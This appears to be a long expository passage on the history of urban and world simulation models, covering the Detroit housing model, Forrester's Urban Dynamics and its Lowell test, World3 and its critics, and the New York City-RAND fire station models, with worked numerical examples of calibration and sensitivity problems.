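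They expected the next version to have still more types of neighbourhood and more zones. They wanted to include the quality of schools, but rich areas tended to have good schools, sound buildings and few rented homes all at once, so they could not tell which of these attracted households. Work on the model continued through the decade. Kain and Apgar (1979), in *Simulation of Housing Market Dynamics*, presented illustrative baseline runs for Chicago and Pittsburgh covering 1960 to 1970.

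Adjusting a model by hand makes a shortage of evidence harder to see. When the tract medians gave an implausible pattern of prices for Detroit, the modellers altered the pattern substantially to agree with what they knew about housing markets in general. When land prices rose sharply in early runs, they changed the rule that set them to use a zone's average location rent instead of its highest, and the prices settled at more reasonable levels. Both changes were sensible. But once they had rewritten a rule because land prices looked wrong, plausible land prices were no longer evidence that the model worked. The fault might have been in the old rule or in the demand equations that fed it, and the new rule would hide either. Ingram and colleagues recorded these changes, but an agency that received only the program and its output could not have known about them.

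### Whether a rich model can be tested

Almost thirty years later, Batty and Torrens (2001) argued in *Modelling complexity* that rich models are inherently hard to test. They start from two traditional rules, that a model should explain as much as possible with as few assumptions as possible and that its builder should validate it. In a simple model, researchers can check every stated assumption against data. A rich model also contains chains of explicit assumptions about processes nobody has observed. Checking only the assumptions that have data is not enough, because the tested and untested parts interact, and a wrong rule in one can cancel out a wrong number in the other.

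To test how the Detroit model treated decaying buildings, the modellers would have needed records of the same homes' condition and value over many years. Almost no such records existed, so they settled for asking whether the results were consistent and likely.

Batty and Torrens use their own simulation of the Chicago region from 1800 to 2000 as an illustration. Its simulated settlers follow seven rules, such as staying close to existing development or building along roads. The resulting map is plausible, if too sprawling. The only data available for comparison show whether each patch of land is developed, which is a crude test of seven rules. Small changes to the rules also produce very different maps.

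Simple models suffer from equifinality too, so Batty and Torrens do not conclude that modellers should go back to them. Richer households often live at the edge of a city, perhaps because they want space and can afford the commute, or perhaps because only the edge had room left for large houses. Batty and Torrens think that both explanations could fit the same city equally well, but would lead a planner to expect different results from building spacious homes near the centre. They therefore see a strong case for including plausible mechanisms that nobody can test, provided that people use the model mainly for learning and argument. Leaving landlords out of a model because the data on them are poor still amounts to assuming that they have no effect.

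In *Theoretical Issues and Practical Alternatives in Model Design*, Ingram, Kain and Ginn (1972) argue that evidence from outside the calibration supported the model's structure, which was a stronger defence than plausibility. The model assumed that people choose a home after they know where they will work. Most earlier studies had found that job changes had little to do with moving house, which, if right, would have undermined the design. But Brown and Kain, using job and housing histories from San Francisco at the NBER, found that about 10 per cent of households moved to a different census tract in a year when the head had not changed jobs, against 25 per cent when the head had taken a job in another part of the region.

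This finding deserves weight because it did not depend on how well the model fitted Detroit and could have gone the other way. Some of those people may have changed jobs because they were already planning to move, so the finding does not show which decision came first. It also does not measure how strongly families respond to price, which a forecast for a housing allowance depends on. Theory helps to narrow the range of forecasts. In the road example, it excludes the last row of the table, because people do not prefer long journeys, and limits the forecast to between 50 and 88 per cent.

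Batty and Torrens suggest that modellers should combine calibration with exploration, varying the assumptions that data cannot settle. Probabilistic calibration, a later method, weights each set of parameters by how well it fits the data. Whether the remaining uncertainty matters depends on the decision. If a council will keep a school open as long as at least 45 per cent of households stay in the zone, it can build the road and keep the school, whichever of the remaining parameter pairs is right. If the school needs 70 per cent, the council has to find out how much people care about travel, which it cannot estimate by fitting the model to the existing data.

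## Forrester's Urban Dynamics

Jay Forrester avoided the data shortage that defeated the Detroit modellers by using hardly any data. His book *Urban Dynamics* (1969) describes a computer model of a hypothetical, typical American city. He concluded from the model that the main federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods did little good or made things worse. He thought a declining city should demolish some of its cheapest housing and encourage businesses to use the land.

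Forrester was an electrical engineer who had managed the design of Whirlwind, an early high-speed digital computer, before joining the management school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1956. He came to cities partly by accident. Wood (2012), in *The Engineers and the Urban System, 1968-1974*, relates that John Collins took a visiting post at MIT in 1968, just after serving two terms as mayor of Boston. Collins needed an accessible office because he had had polio, and the vacant one was next to Forrester's. The two talked regularly, joined by property developers and businessmen who had helped Collins rebuild central Boston. By Wood's account, the model used no empirical evidence, and Collins had to judge whether it was accurate.

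### Stocks, flows and the simulated city

Forrester's method, system dynamics, describes the world as stocks that change through flows. A city's stock of worker housing grows when builders add to it and shrinks when it decays. The program calculates the flows from the present stocks, updates the stocks, and repeats. The modeller links stocks and flows in feedback loops, so that a stock affects the flows that later change it. A balancing loop resists change. For example, when homes become crowded, fewer people move in, and the crowding stops getting worse. A reinforcing loop amplifies change, as when investors see new buildings as a sign that a district has a future and put up more. Forrester had applied the method to companies before he applied it to cities, and he soon applied it to the whole world in work that led to the World3 model.

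The simulated city has 22 flows and nine main stocks.

| | Newest or best paid | Middle | Oldest or worst paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | New enterprise | Mature business | Declining industry |
| Housing | Premium | Worker | Underemployed |
| People | Managers and professionals | Labour | Underemployed |

The underemployed include people without work and people in unskilled or marginal jobs. They can rise into the labour group, and skilled workers can rise into management or fall back. Businesses and homes move only from left to right as they age. According to The Harvard Crimson's *An Answer From the Computer* (1971), a premium home normally becomes worker housing after about 30 years. It spends about 50 years in that class and 50 more as underemployed housing.

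Suppose building stops in a city with 30,000 premium homes, 20,000 worker homes and 10,000 underemployed homes. Over the next year, a thirtieth of the premium homes (1,000) decline into worker housing, and a fiftieth of the worker homes (400) decline into underemployed housing. Owners demolish a fiftieth of the underemployed homes (200). The city now has 29,000 premium homes, 20,600 worker homes and 10,200 underemployed homes, so its stock of the cheapest housing has grown even though nobody has built any.

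Building nearly stops in the model because the city's land area is fixed. Alfeld, a former director of MIT's research on the model, explains in his 1995 memoir *Urban dynamics* that a curve links the rate of construction to the share of land in use. A nearly empty city builds slowly because it lacks supporting buildings and infrastructure. Construction speeds up as the land fills, then slows as the good sites run out, until it can go only as fast as demolition clears land.

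In the model, people move in or out according to the city's "attractiveness" compared with everywhere else. For the underemployed, the model calculates attractiveness by multiplying factors for housing, jobs, public spending, the chance of moving up, and any low-cost housing programme. Migrants notice changes only after a delay. Alfeld describes the underlying principle as a theory of relative attractiveness, in which free migration prevents any place from staying more attractive than the rest. Forrester called the rest of the world a "limitless environment", which can send or absorb any number of people without changing.

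The simulation starts with mostly empty land and runs for 250 years. Business, housing and the labour force grow exponentially for about a century, until the land is full. New enterprise then drops sharply. Aging businesses employ fewer people, while aging homes hold more people on lower incomes. Stagnation sets in around year 150. After a few shrinking cycles of renewal and decay, the city settles into an equilibrium with little new enterprise, few chances of promotion and a large underemployed population.

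### How low-cost housing does harm in the model

The book is notorious mainly for one feedback loop, which a simplified example with invented numbers can show. Suppose a city has 10,000 poor families, 10,000 homes they can afford and 10,000 jobs open to them. Its attractiveness is homes per family multiplied by jobs per family, which gives 1, the same as everywhere else. Families move in when attractiveness rises above 1 and leave when it falls below.

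| | Homes | Jobs | Families after migration | Homes per family | Jobs per family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| City builds 2,100 homes | 12,100 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| The new homes also displace 1,900 jobs | 12,100 | 8,100 | 9,900 | 1.22 | 0.82 |
| City instead demolishes 1,900 homes | 8,100 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| Businesses also add 2,100 jobs on the cleared land | 8,100 | 12,100 | 9,900 | 0.82 | 1.22 |

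The new homes raise the city's attractiveness to 1.21. Poor families move in from elsewhere until there are 11,000 of them, at which point scarcer jobs exactly offset the better housing. The homes also stand on land that businesses could have used. If the city loses 1,900 jobs as a result, some families leave, and there are four jobs for every five that remain. In Forrester's model, the larger poor population also needs more public spending per head, so taxes rise and deter new enterprise, while existing businesses keep ageing.

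Demolition reverses the loop. Jobs per family rise to 1.11 before any business has moved in, because 1,000 families have left. This counts as an improvement in the model, which does not track what happens to those families.

Forrester simulated four common programmes over 50 years each. A job programme drew in so many underemployed people that the city ended up with the same problem on a larger scale. The Harvard Crimson reports that he assumed job training cost the city nothing, reached 5 per cent of the underemployed a year and never failed. Even so, in-migration cancelled almost all the benefit. Federal aid raised the underemployed population by 8 per cent and the number of underemployed people per available job by 9 per cent.

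The low-cost housing programme did worst. It aimed to house 5 per cent of the underemployed each year but averaged 2.5 per cent because it ran short of land and workers, and even at that rate it badly hurt new enterprise. The policy that revived the city demolished 5 per cent of the most deteriorated housing each year and made it easier to start businesses. *Questioning Forrester's Ethics* (Clancy and Zaini) reports that business and the better-paid groups grew over the next 50 years, while the underemployed population fell.

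### What happened when critics changed the model

Forrester had stated his assumptions, so critics could rerun his model with different ones. Thompson, Hovmand and colleagues (2026) note in *Urban Dynamics Modeling Methods for Regional Health Equity* that *Urban Dynamics* had a reputation for transparency when other urban models were losing credibility because they lacked it.

*Assumptions In Forrester's Urban Dynamics Model And Their Implications* (Babcock, 1972) used a "normalized" version of the model to expose bias built into its assumptions. When Babcock then modified the model to fit urban data, its equilibrium changed. Forrester tested his policies on a city that had already settled into stagnation, so a different equilibrium can change the starting point for every policy comparison.

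Jaeckel (1972), in *Forrester's Urban Dynamics*, set out to find which assumptions controlled the model's results, on the principle that a prediction should be judged by the assumptions that produce it. Jaeckel varied the rates at which businesses and homes age, the multipliers that govern competition for land, and the ratio of underemployed to skilled jobs, and tried a different account of how industry renews itself. Many of Forrester's assumptions were curves he had drawn without data, so a critic who preferred another curve had as much evidence as he did.

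The most revealing test compared Forrester's model with two others that covered more of the country. Leo Kadanoff, a physicist, began simulating urban problems after moving to Brown University in 1969, according to Physics Today's *Leo Philip Kadanoff*. In *Public Policy Conclusions from Urban Growth Models*, Kadanoff and Weinblatt (1972) used all three models to compare three ways of reducing urban poverty: training unskilled people, creating extra jobs for skilled workers, and clearing "excess" housing to free land for industry.

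| Model | What it contained | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Forrester's city | One city in an unchanging national environment | Only clearance works |
| Many cities | All the nation's central cities, with migration between them | Clearance and training work, but providing jobs does not |
| National economy | Cities and suburbs together | Providing jobs can work |

Migration probably explains why the verdict on training changed. When the model covers only one city, training its poor residents gives that city better prospects than other places, and it draws newcomers from an unlimited pool. When the model also includes the places migrants come from, and every central city runs the same programme, no city becomes more attractive than the others, so the extra newcomers don't arrive and the benefit stays with the people who were trained.

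The benefit of clearance in the invented town depends on where the boundary is drawn. Two identical copies of the town, side by side, would have 20,000 jobs and 20,000 poor families, who in this example can move only between the two. If one town demolishes 1,900 homes, it ends up with 9,474 families and 1.06 jobs for each, while its neighbour has 10,526 families and 0.95 jobs for each. The pair still has one job per family. If both towns demolish, nobody moves, and each has the same number of jobs but fewer homes. The only real gain would come from jobs that businesses create on the cleared land.

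Clearance still reduced poverty in the many-city model, so some gain of that kind presumably occurred there, but its size in a real city was a separate question. In *An Examination of Four Housing Policies for New York City*, Rider (1972) started from Forrester's model and built one of New York's housing market, using the city's own figures for the housing stock, rents, running costs and returns on capital. In Rider's model, as in Forrester's, restricting new housing and demolishing more slums drove the poor out by leaving them nowhere adequate to live. But this had little effect on the number of jobs, upward mobility or the arrival of skilled workers, so the policy improved the city's averages mainly by driving out the poor.

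Forrester's recommendation therefore depended on where he drew the model's boundary. Widening the boundary from one city to all central cities was enough to turn training from a failure into a success. The finding on jobs is weaker evidence for this, because Kadanoff and Weinblatt completely revised the model to represent the national economy, and something other than the wider boundary may have changed the result.

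Forrester's one-city model suits a mayor who acts alone, because the mayor's city does face migration from the rest of the country. But Forrester used the model to argue against national programmes. Congress and the federal housing department acted on many cities at once, so they could not count a family's move from Boston to Providence as a reduction in poverty.

The suburbs raised the same difficulty. Clancy and Zaini describe a later extension of the model in which suburbs drained the city's resources and commuters took its jobs. Other researchers divided the city into as many as 16 zones and found that a policy could appear to succeed in some zones while harming others.

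Forrester also largely left out race, although federal clearance had fallen heavily on black neighbourhoods. He folded prejudice and legal restrictions into a constant mobility coefficient. In an appendix, he tested what happens when more poor people arrive and the suburbs reject black families, and found that underemployed people became more concentrated in ageing housing. But his main argument relied on families who lost their homes being free to move elsewhere, and in 1969 many black families had far fewer places to go than the model implied.

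### The federal test in Lowell

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) gave Forrester's group $210,000 for a two-year effort to validate the model, and appointed a committee of urban experts to judge the results. Alfeld says that HUD insisted on including some of the model's harshest critics. Forrester's group chose Lowell, a declining manufacturing town in Massachusetts, as its test case. *Lowell dynamics* (Schroeder, 1972), an MIT master's thesis that Forrester supervised, had already applied the model there in a preliminary way.

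The committee's members had trained in econometrics, the statistical estimation of economic relationships from data. They accepted a relationship in the model only if published data or solid research supported it. Forrester had supplied little of either, so they rejected nearly everything. The modellers asked them to suggest other hypotheses for the model to test. HUD replied that if the committee found a hypothesis weak but did not correct it, "this isn't evidence that the hypothesis should stand." Forrester answered that the objections assumed the practices of other kinds of modelling, and that system dynamics was strong because it worked differently.

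HUD was right that the burden of proof was on the model's builders. Critics of a model do not have to produce a better one, particularly when its builders want a federal agency to act on it. But leaving a process out is also an assumption, as Batty and Torrens argued, and requiring data for every relationship would have excluded most of what the model was meant to represent.

Neither side seems to have made the model's boundary central to the dispute, though Kadanoff and Weinblatt had published their comparison in April 1972. Even if a committee had checked every relationship inside Forrester's city and found good data for all of them, it still would not have known whether training would work if the federal government paid for it everywhere.

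The modellers' evidence for Lowell was thin. They altered a few parameters until the model reproduced the town's historical growth curve, but had only census population counts and some newspaper stories to check its account of past housing and jobs. Many combinations of parameters could probably have produced the same curve, which is the problem of equifinality again, and matching total population is weak evidence about what demolition would do. The disagreement grew worse because the model ran on a mainframe that the committee could not readily use. Its members could not try out their own ideas and were unwilling to rely on the modellers to interpret the results.

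Lowell had 12 per cent unemployment, and its politicians were much less interested in validation. They took from the model the idea that old mills occupied land needed for new jobs. Alfeld's best example is a modern factory near a highway, which a defence firm had built and then put up for sale after losing its government contract. The firm lent it to the school board for a year, and people called the school "Factory High". The board then declined to buy the building cheaply, arguing in public that no new industry could use it if the school stayed. Six months later Wang Industries bought it and brought 1,000 jobs.

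Alfeld concedes that too much else was happening in Lowell to isolate the model's contribution, but insists that those who worked there know it helped. The school board's public reasoning suggests that the idea had influence. The simulation itself is harder to credit, since a council doesn't need to simulate 250 years of a city's life to see that a factory site is valuable to a town with 12 per cent unemployment. Lowell also strictly enforced its building code to get owners to renovate homes, and the council had recently rejected a plan to demolish slum housing after residents protested. HUD concluded that the group had nothing to offer.

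### Forrester's defence, and who paid in Concord

In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (1971), Forrester made a broader case than the one HUD was judging. He argued that social systems behave in ways that defeat obvious remedies, and that government programmes often produce ineffective or harmful results nobody expected. In his view, officials who distrusted computer models were still relying on unwritten models in their heads. He also held that people are bad at following several feedback loops with long delays, which a computer does without mistakes.

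Much of this is persuasive. Cheap housing can draw people to a place with no work for them, and a planner who ignores migration will overestimate what a local programme achieves. Writing the assumptions down also let other people test them, as Kadanoff and Weinblatt did in their comparison. *System Dynamics Approach to Urban Planning* (1974) concluded that the model did not represent a city accurately but that the method had great potential. Helweg (1979), in *Large-Scale Urban Modeling*, thought system dynamics valid if modellers confined it to one sector of the city, and proposed a model of education. That advice addresses Lee's complaint that models attempt too much, but a model of one sector can still leave out the places people move to.

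Forrester's defence, that intuition fails in complex systems, doesn't justify the confidence of his recommendations. It gives a reason to doubt existing programmes but no reason to believe his simulation, whose curves he drew largely by intuition. He called the research preliminary, yet he proposed changes to national policy based on it.

He also attributed much of the opposition to how long the argument took to understand. In a 1989 address quoted in *How the Urban Decay Crisis Was Solved*, he recalled that people needed three to five hours. City officials and black residents of the inner city grew more hostile during that time, and he thought they would have walked out if they had been free to. But someone who follows the loop for five hours will usually accept its conclusion because it follows from the assumptions, even though those hours do nothing to change what the model includes or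 leaves out.

Forrester's theory later reached a much larger audience through SimCity, the 1989 city-building computer game. Bunk's *Model Metropolis* recounts how Will Wright drew on Forrester's book in designing it. The sociologist Paul Starr worried that players would absorb assumptions from code they could not inspect, such as the rule that low taxes bring growth.

Alfeld applied the theory more successfully in smaller places. In Concord, a well-off town near Boston where Forrester lived, residents wanted to stop growth. Alfeld built them simple models of what made the town attractive, and they took time to understand how the models worked. The town bought building plots along its scenic roads and limited the expansion of its utilities. Its population rose only from 15,000 in 1970 to 16,500 in 1990, while the price of a three-bedroom house went from $42,500 to more than $300,000.

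Alfeld considered this a success and observed that only the newcomers paid for it. Young families who could no longer afford Concord had to live elsewhere, outside the area the town's models covered. He was franker about the models' boundary when he discussed Forrester's plan for reviving cities, which assumed that a city could draw in poor people, give them skills and incomes, and send them on to places with room for them. Forrester himself had noted that this described nineteenth-century America, which still had a frontier to settle.

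## The World3 model and the search for its breaking points

Forrester's city model did not cover the places poor families went when they left the city. In 1971 he published World2, a model of the whole world, which had no outside for people to move to. A group at MIT that included Donella and Dennis Meadows expanded it into World3. The Club of Rome, an international group concerned about the planet's future, sponsored the work, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) made it famous.

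The book presented 12 scenarios covering 1900 to 2100 (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023, *Recalibration of limits to growth*). In the best known, the "standard run", the world continues as before, and industry, food production and population grow until dwindling resources cause them to decline in the twenty-first century. Only a scenario that stabilized population and industrial output avoided collapse altogether.

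### How growth turns into collapse

World3 has about 150 equations, according to *Computation and the Human Predicament* in American Scientist. They form five sectors, as Costa-Alves, Gourdain and Gallard (2026) explain in *Numerical Optimization in System Dynamics Models*.

| Sector | What it tracks | Effect on the other sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Population | People in four age groups | Supplies labour and needs food |
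| Capital | Factories, services and their output | Pays for farming and new factories, uses resources, pollutes |
| Agriculture | Farmland, its fertility, food | Scarce food shortens lives and draws investment from industry |
| Non-renewable resources | One stock for all fuels and minerals | Extraction costs rise as the stock shrinks |
| Pollution | One stock of long-lasting pollutants | Shortens lives and damages land |

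Two reinforcing loops drive growth. A larger population has more children, and more factories produce more output to invest in new factories. Death, the wearing out of capital, soil erosion, pollution and resource depletion all work against growth.

In the standard run, resources run short first. Extraction becomes more expensive, industrial output falls, and investment in farming falls with it. Food then becomes scarce and the death rate rises. The decline is steep partly because the model contains long delays. If a population grows by 2 per cent a year and stops growing only 30 years after it passes the number its land can feed, it ends up 81 per cent above that number.

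When the modellers doubled the initial resources and added recycling, growth lasted longer and pollution caused the collapse instead. They considered this result central because it suggested that an economy that escapes one limit will run into another.

### The dispute over data

The economist William Nordhaus attacked World2 in 1973 as "measurement without data". He objected that Forrester had not taken any of the model's 43 variables, or any of the relationships between them, from empirical studies. The chemist Ugo Bardi, who defends the world models, describes the dispute in Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018).

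Nordhaus's evidence included a graph of birth rates and national income in several countries. Beside the data, he drew the curve that World2 would produce if consumption of goods other than food changed and everything else stayed fixed. The curve looked nothing like the data. Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) replied in *The debate on World dynamics* that food supply, crowding and pollution had not stayed fixed in those countries. When they ran the whole model, its birth rates changed with income roughly as they had in history.

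That was a good answer to the graph, but it did not show how strongly each influence acts. Several influences combine to produce the birth rate, and other combinations of strengths could produce a similar curve, as with the price coefficients in Detroit. Bardi also points out that Newton did not derive the law of gravity by fitting curves to data. But astronomers could check Newton's law against precise records of the planets, whereas nobody had records of how a worldwide shortage of resources affects death rates.

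Other critics were more measured about the data. In *Models of Doom* (1973), a group at the University of Sussex examined World3's sources in detail. They criticized some of the model's approximations and thought the data too thin for some of its purposes, but according to Bardi none of them claimed it had no data. Nordhaus later conceded that the modellers seemed to have made some attempt to calibrate a few equations, such as the one for population.

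World3's quantities were also hard to match with official statistics. In a 1992 sequel, the modellers proposed that the world settle for industrial output of $350 per person a year, which they equated with South Korea's. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, put South Korea's output per person at $7,190. Dennis Meadows explained that the $350 referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars, but by Nordhaus's estimate it was still far too low. A government would have had to establish what the $350 measured before it could act on the proposal.

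### A quarter of one per cent

Nordhaus's 1992 paper shifted the argument from World3's data to its structure. The model did not allow for continuing technical progress, a steady rise in what people can produce from the same labour, land, capital and resources. Nordhaus built a much simpler growth model to see how much this omission mattered.

In the simple model, labour accounts for 60 per cent of output, capital for 20 per cent, and land and resources for 10 per cent each. Population grows by 1 per cent a year, and the economy uses 0.5 per cent of its remaining resources each year. Population growth spreads the fixed land and shrinking resources over more people, which creates a drag of 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.25 per cent a year. Output per person grows at the rate of technical progress minus this drag, divided by 0.8, because extra output also adds to capital.

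| Technical progress per year | Growth in output per person per year | Output per person after 100 years (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.31% | 73 |
| 0.25% | 0% | 100 |
| 1% | 0.94% | 255 |
| 2% | 2.19% | 891 |

Historical progress in developed countries has been 1 to 2 per cent a year, well above the threshold. The sensitivity runs in *The Limits to Growth* could not have shown this because they varied the size of the limits but left out technical progress. When use of a resource grows by 3 per cent a year, doubling a stock that would have lasted a century makes it last little more than 20 years longer.

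The simple model also makes the strong assumption that labour and capital can always replace land and resources. Nordhaus conceded that decline would follow if the economy depended on something it could neither replace nor learn to use more sparingly. Both models therefore rest on an empirical question about substitution and progress, which cannot be answered by running them further into the future.

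### Changing many parameters at once

In their 1992 book, the modellers wrote that overshoot and collapse had been by far the most frequent outcome in thousands of runs. The significance of that frequency depends on which runs they tried.

Suppose a model forecasts a famine whenever its food score falls below 1, and the score is 0.8 multiplied by three uncertain factors, such as crop yield, farmland and the share of the harvest that reaches people. Each factor is 1 in the standard run but could be 10 per cent higher. Raising one factor by 10 per cent gives a score of 0.88, and raising two gives 0.968. The model forecasts a famine in every such run, so the forecast looks robust. Raising all three gives 1.065, and the model no longer forecasts a famine.

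In *Parameter sensitivity of the Limits to Growth world model*, Vermeulen and De Jongh (1976) tested how World3 responds to small changes in its parameters. Duplessix (2021) reports in *Validity and Robustness of System Dynamics Global Models* that they could change the model's results qualitatively by varying certain parameters by only 10 per cent. A qualitative change is more damaging than a shift in the date of a peak, because a modeller would rarely know such parameters to within 10 per cent.

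Finding such combinations by hand takes luck or a good understanding of the model. Testing 35 parameters one at a time, at a high and a low value each, takes 70 runs, but testing every combination of high, low and standard values would take about 50 million billion. Miller (1998), an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed in *Active Nonlinear Tests (ANTs) of Complex Simulation Models* using a search algorithm to look for combinations that "break" the model's conclusion.

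Miller listed genetic algorithms, which are search methods that imitate natural selection, among the paper's keywords. To test a model with one, an analyst sets a range for each parameter, and the program draws a batch of random parameter sets from those ranges. It runs the model with each set and scores the set by how far the forecast moves from the original. The program then discards the low scorers, makes new sets by combining the high scorers and altering a few values, and repeats. The search can therefore find parameters that have little effect alone but a large effect in combination.

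When Miller tested World3 in this way, the search uncovered small but powerful nonlinear effects that might point to weaknesses in the model. This was an early case of a researcher deliberately running an optimizer against a social simulator. The search worked like the policy optimizers described earlier, except that it varied the model's assumptions instead of the policy, and a high score suggested a weakness in the model.

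When a search finds parameter values that break a forecast, modellers learn which parameters to measure more carefully. The forecast may still be right, since those values may be false. If the search finds no such values, the forecast has passed a harder test than a set of runs chosen by the modeller, though a genetic algorithm can miss a combination that would break it. A search over parameters also cannot add a process that the model lacks, such as technical progress.

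Heath et al. (2019) instead varied World3's inputs at random, in line with the errors in the underlying data. Population had a normalized standard deviation of 0.43, meaning that the typical run differed from the average by about two fifths, but the trends remained predictable. This is compatible with Vermeulen and De Jongh's result, because a directed search can find combinations of inputs that random sampling rarely produces. In the famine example, if each factor varies independently and evenly between 10 per cent below and 10 per cent above its standard value, only about 1 random draw in 150 avoids the famine.

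Researchers have since combined this kind of testing with the search for policies. *Environmental policy in the context of complex systems* (2026) deals with agent-based models, which simulate many separate actors and involve chance, so scoring one combination of policy and state variables can take many runs. It recommends starting with ten combinations per variable, or 200 for a model with 20 variables. A statistical model then estimates the scores of untested combinations. A second algorithm searches for the best policy with the state variables fixed, and an analyst can repeat the search under other conditions to see whether the same policy is still best.

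### Patterns and forecasts

World3's defenders answer that the scenarios were never predictions. They argue, as do Nebel and colleagues, that the modellers wanted to show how a system with exponential growth behaves, and that the pattern matters more than the value of any one parameter.

The 1972 book was less cautious than its defenders. It called the most probable result of present trends "a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline in both population and industrial capacity," and said that, without major change, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest." The defence also does not answer Vermeulen and De Jongh's test or Nordhaus's simple model, because both concern the pattern itself.

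Comparisons with later data are a better defence. In *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, Turner (2008) compared the scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000 and found that the standard run fitted best. The modellers had published that run before most of those years, so the comparison was validation rather than calibration. In *Update to Limits to Growth*, Herrington used newer data and the 2005 version of the model. The closest matches were the scenario with doubled resources and one with very rapid technological improvement.

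The standard run ends in collapse from a lack of resources, the doubled-resources run ends in collapse from pollution, and the technology run postpones serious decline until late in the century. Yet all three resemble the record so far, because all three show growth over that period. A government that trusted the standard run would try to save resources, while one that trusted the doubled-resources run would first try to cut pollution.

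### Why a better fit did not settle the policy question

Nebel and colleagues recalibrated World3 in 2023. They adjusted 35 parameters one at a time, keeping each change that brought the model closer to about 50 years of data. For each data series, they measured error as the typical gap between model and data, divided by the average of the data. Overall error fell by 18 per cent, from 0.33 in the standard run to 0.27.

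| Series | Error in standard run | Error after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Industrial output | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Pollution | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Human welfare index | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Resources | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Food per person | 1.06 | 1.11 |

The population match is excellent, with an error of about 2 per cent. For industrial output, pollution, resources and food, the comparison is between yearly rates of change, so an error above 1 for food means that the typical miss was larger than the average yearly change.

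Some of the new parameter values make no sense as descriptions of the world. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 0.75 to 1.02, which would mean more workers than people of working age. The delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to more than 110, which helped push the pollution peak back by about half a century. Different starting resource stocks led to different parameter sets that fitted about equally well, another case of equifinality. Every version still overshot and collapsed, which gives the pattern some support. But resources and pollution, the two possible causes of the collapse, were the sectors the researchers found hardest to compare with data. They also cautioned that the model's relationships hold only while the world is growing.

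Costa-Alves and colleagues found a gap of this kind in 2026, when they fitted 54 of World3's constants to data for 1960 to 2020. In the model, pollution raises death rates only above a certain level, and the world stayed below that level from 1970 to 2020. The data therefore cannot determine how deadly pollution becomes above it. As an invented example, suppose that each point above a pollution index of 10 shortens lives by some unknown amount, and that a treaty would lower the peak from 20 to 12. The treaty would add 0.8 years to life expectancy if the unknown amount is a tenth of a year, and eight years if it is a whole year. Because the index never reached 10 in the past, both values fit the historical data equally well, so a good fit cannot show how much the treaty would help.

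A policy optimizer then used the calibrated model to choose how the world should divide industrial output among farming, consumption and services in each decade up to 2100, with the remainder going back into industry. It looked for the best division for each balance between human welfare and ecological footprint. One intermediate policy achieved about half of the possible cut in footprint and kept more than nine tenths of the welfare. All the optimized policies did better than business as usual on the model's own measures and invested less in industry.

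Costa-Alves and colleagues offered this as a demonstration of method and judged World3 too coarse to guide practical environmental policy. The advice to invest less in industry is especially doubtful. The model has no mechanism for raising productivity, and its industrial output grew more slowly than actual output after the 2000s. In World3, a new factory mainly adds output while increasing pollution and speeding up resource depletion. If factories also bring better techniques, as they often have, the model underestimates what the world would lose by not building them. The optimizer also could not have recommended cleaner factories, because it could only change how output was divided.

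## The fire station models in New York City

In the 1970s, New York City officials used a set of computer models to help decide which fire companies to close, and then closed them. No official could simply carry out World3's advice in this way, because nobody governs the whole world. The fire models were much smaller than the urban models that planners were abandoning at the time. They covered a single service, and the most important of them was a formula that anyone could work out on a desk calculator. They come close to the simple, single-problem models that Lee had recommended.

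Alarms in New York rose from 116,000 to 227,000 a year in the five years to 1968, while firefighting resources barely grew, as Green and Kolesar (2004) recall in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*. Some fire companies, each an engine or ladder truck with its crew, answered more than 8,000 alarms a year, nearly one an hour. Mayor John Lindsay's administration hired the RAND Corporation, which wanted civilian work alongside its military research, and the partnership became the New York City-RAND Institute. The fire project ran from January 1968 to September 1975. Peter Kolesar worked on it, so the 2004 article is partly a participant's account. The analysts rode to fires, slept in firehouses and spent months cleaning up five years of alarm records that nobody had analysed.

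### From a simulation to a square root

The analysts first built a simulation, because trying out new dispatch rules on real fires would have been dangerous. The user supplies a list of alarms, with the location of each, the number of companies it needs and how long they will work there. The program dispatches companies that are free, calculates when they arrive, keeps them busy for the stated time and returns them to their stations. Walker (1975), in *The Deployment of Emergency Services*, a guide to the project's models, put the cost of simulating 4,000 alarms at about $100.

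Kolesar, after days in a room papered with maps of fires and firehouses, began to wonder why there was no simple law of fire protection. Edward Blum, who led the project, replied at once that response distance falls with the square root of the number of companies. If N companies share an area A evenly, each covers a patch of A/N square miles, and a typical trip is proportional to the width of the patch, which is the square root of its area. Companies already at a fire cannot respond, so the working version of the rule subtracts them:

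D = k√(A / (M − b))

D is the average distance in miles from a fire to the closest free company, M is the number of companies stationed in the area, and b is the average number that are busy. The constant k is about 0.55 for fire engines. Multiplying the number of alarms per hour by the company-hours of work per alarm gives b.

The analysts also needed to convert distance into travel time. In the summer of 1971 they gave stopwatches to 15 companies. Some firefighters threw the watches against the firehouse walls, but the analysts collected data on more than 2,000 trips. Walker gives formulas with typical values from several cities, where D is the distance in miles. For trips longer than 0.38 miles, the time in minutes is 0.65 + 1.7D. For shorter trips, on which an engine never reaches cruising speed, it is 2.1√D.

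Suppose two districts each cover 4 square miles. The quiet one has 5 companies, all normally free. The other has many fires and 10 companies, of which 1 is busy in the morning and 6 in the evening. In the quiet district, D is 0.55 × √(4/5), or 0.49 miles, which takes about 89 seconds to travel.

| District | Free companies | Travel time (seconds) | After one closure | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
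| Quiet | 5 | 89.2 | 95.1 | 5.9 |
| Many fires, morning | 9 | 76.3 | 78.7 | 2.4 |
| Many fires, evening | 4 | 95.1 | 103.8 | 8.7 |

The city should close a company in the district with many fires if it uses the morning figures, but that is the worst place to close one if it uses the evening figures. The delays are small in every case because a square root changes slowly, so losing a tenth of the free companies lengthens the average trip by only about 5 per cent.

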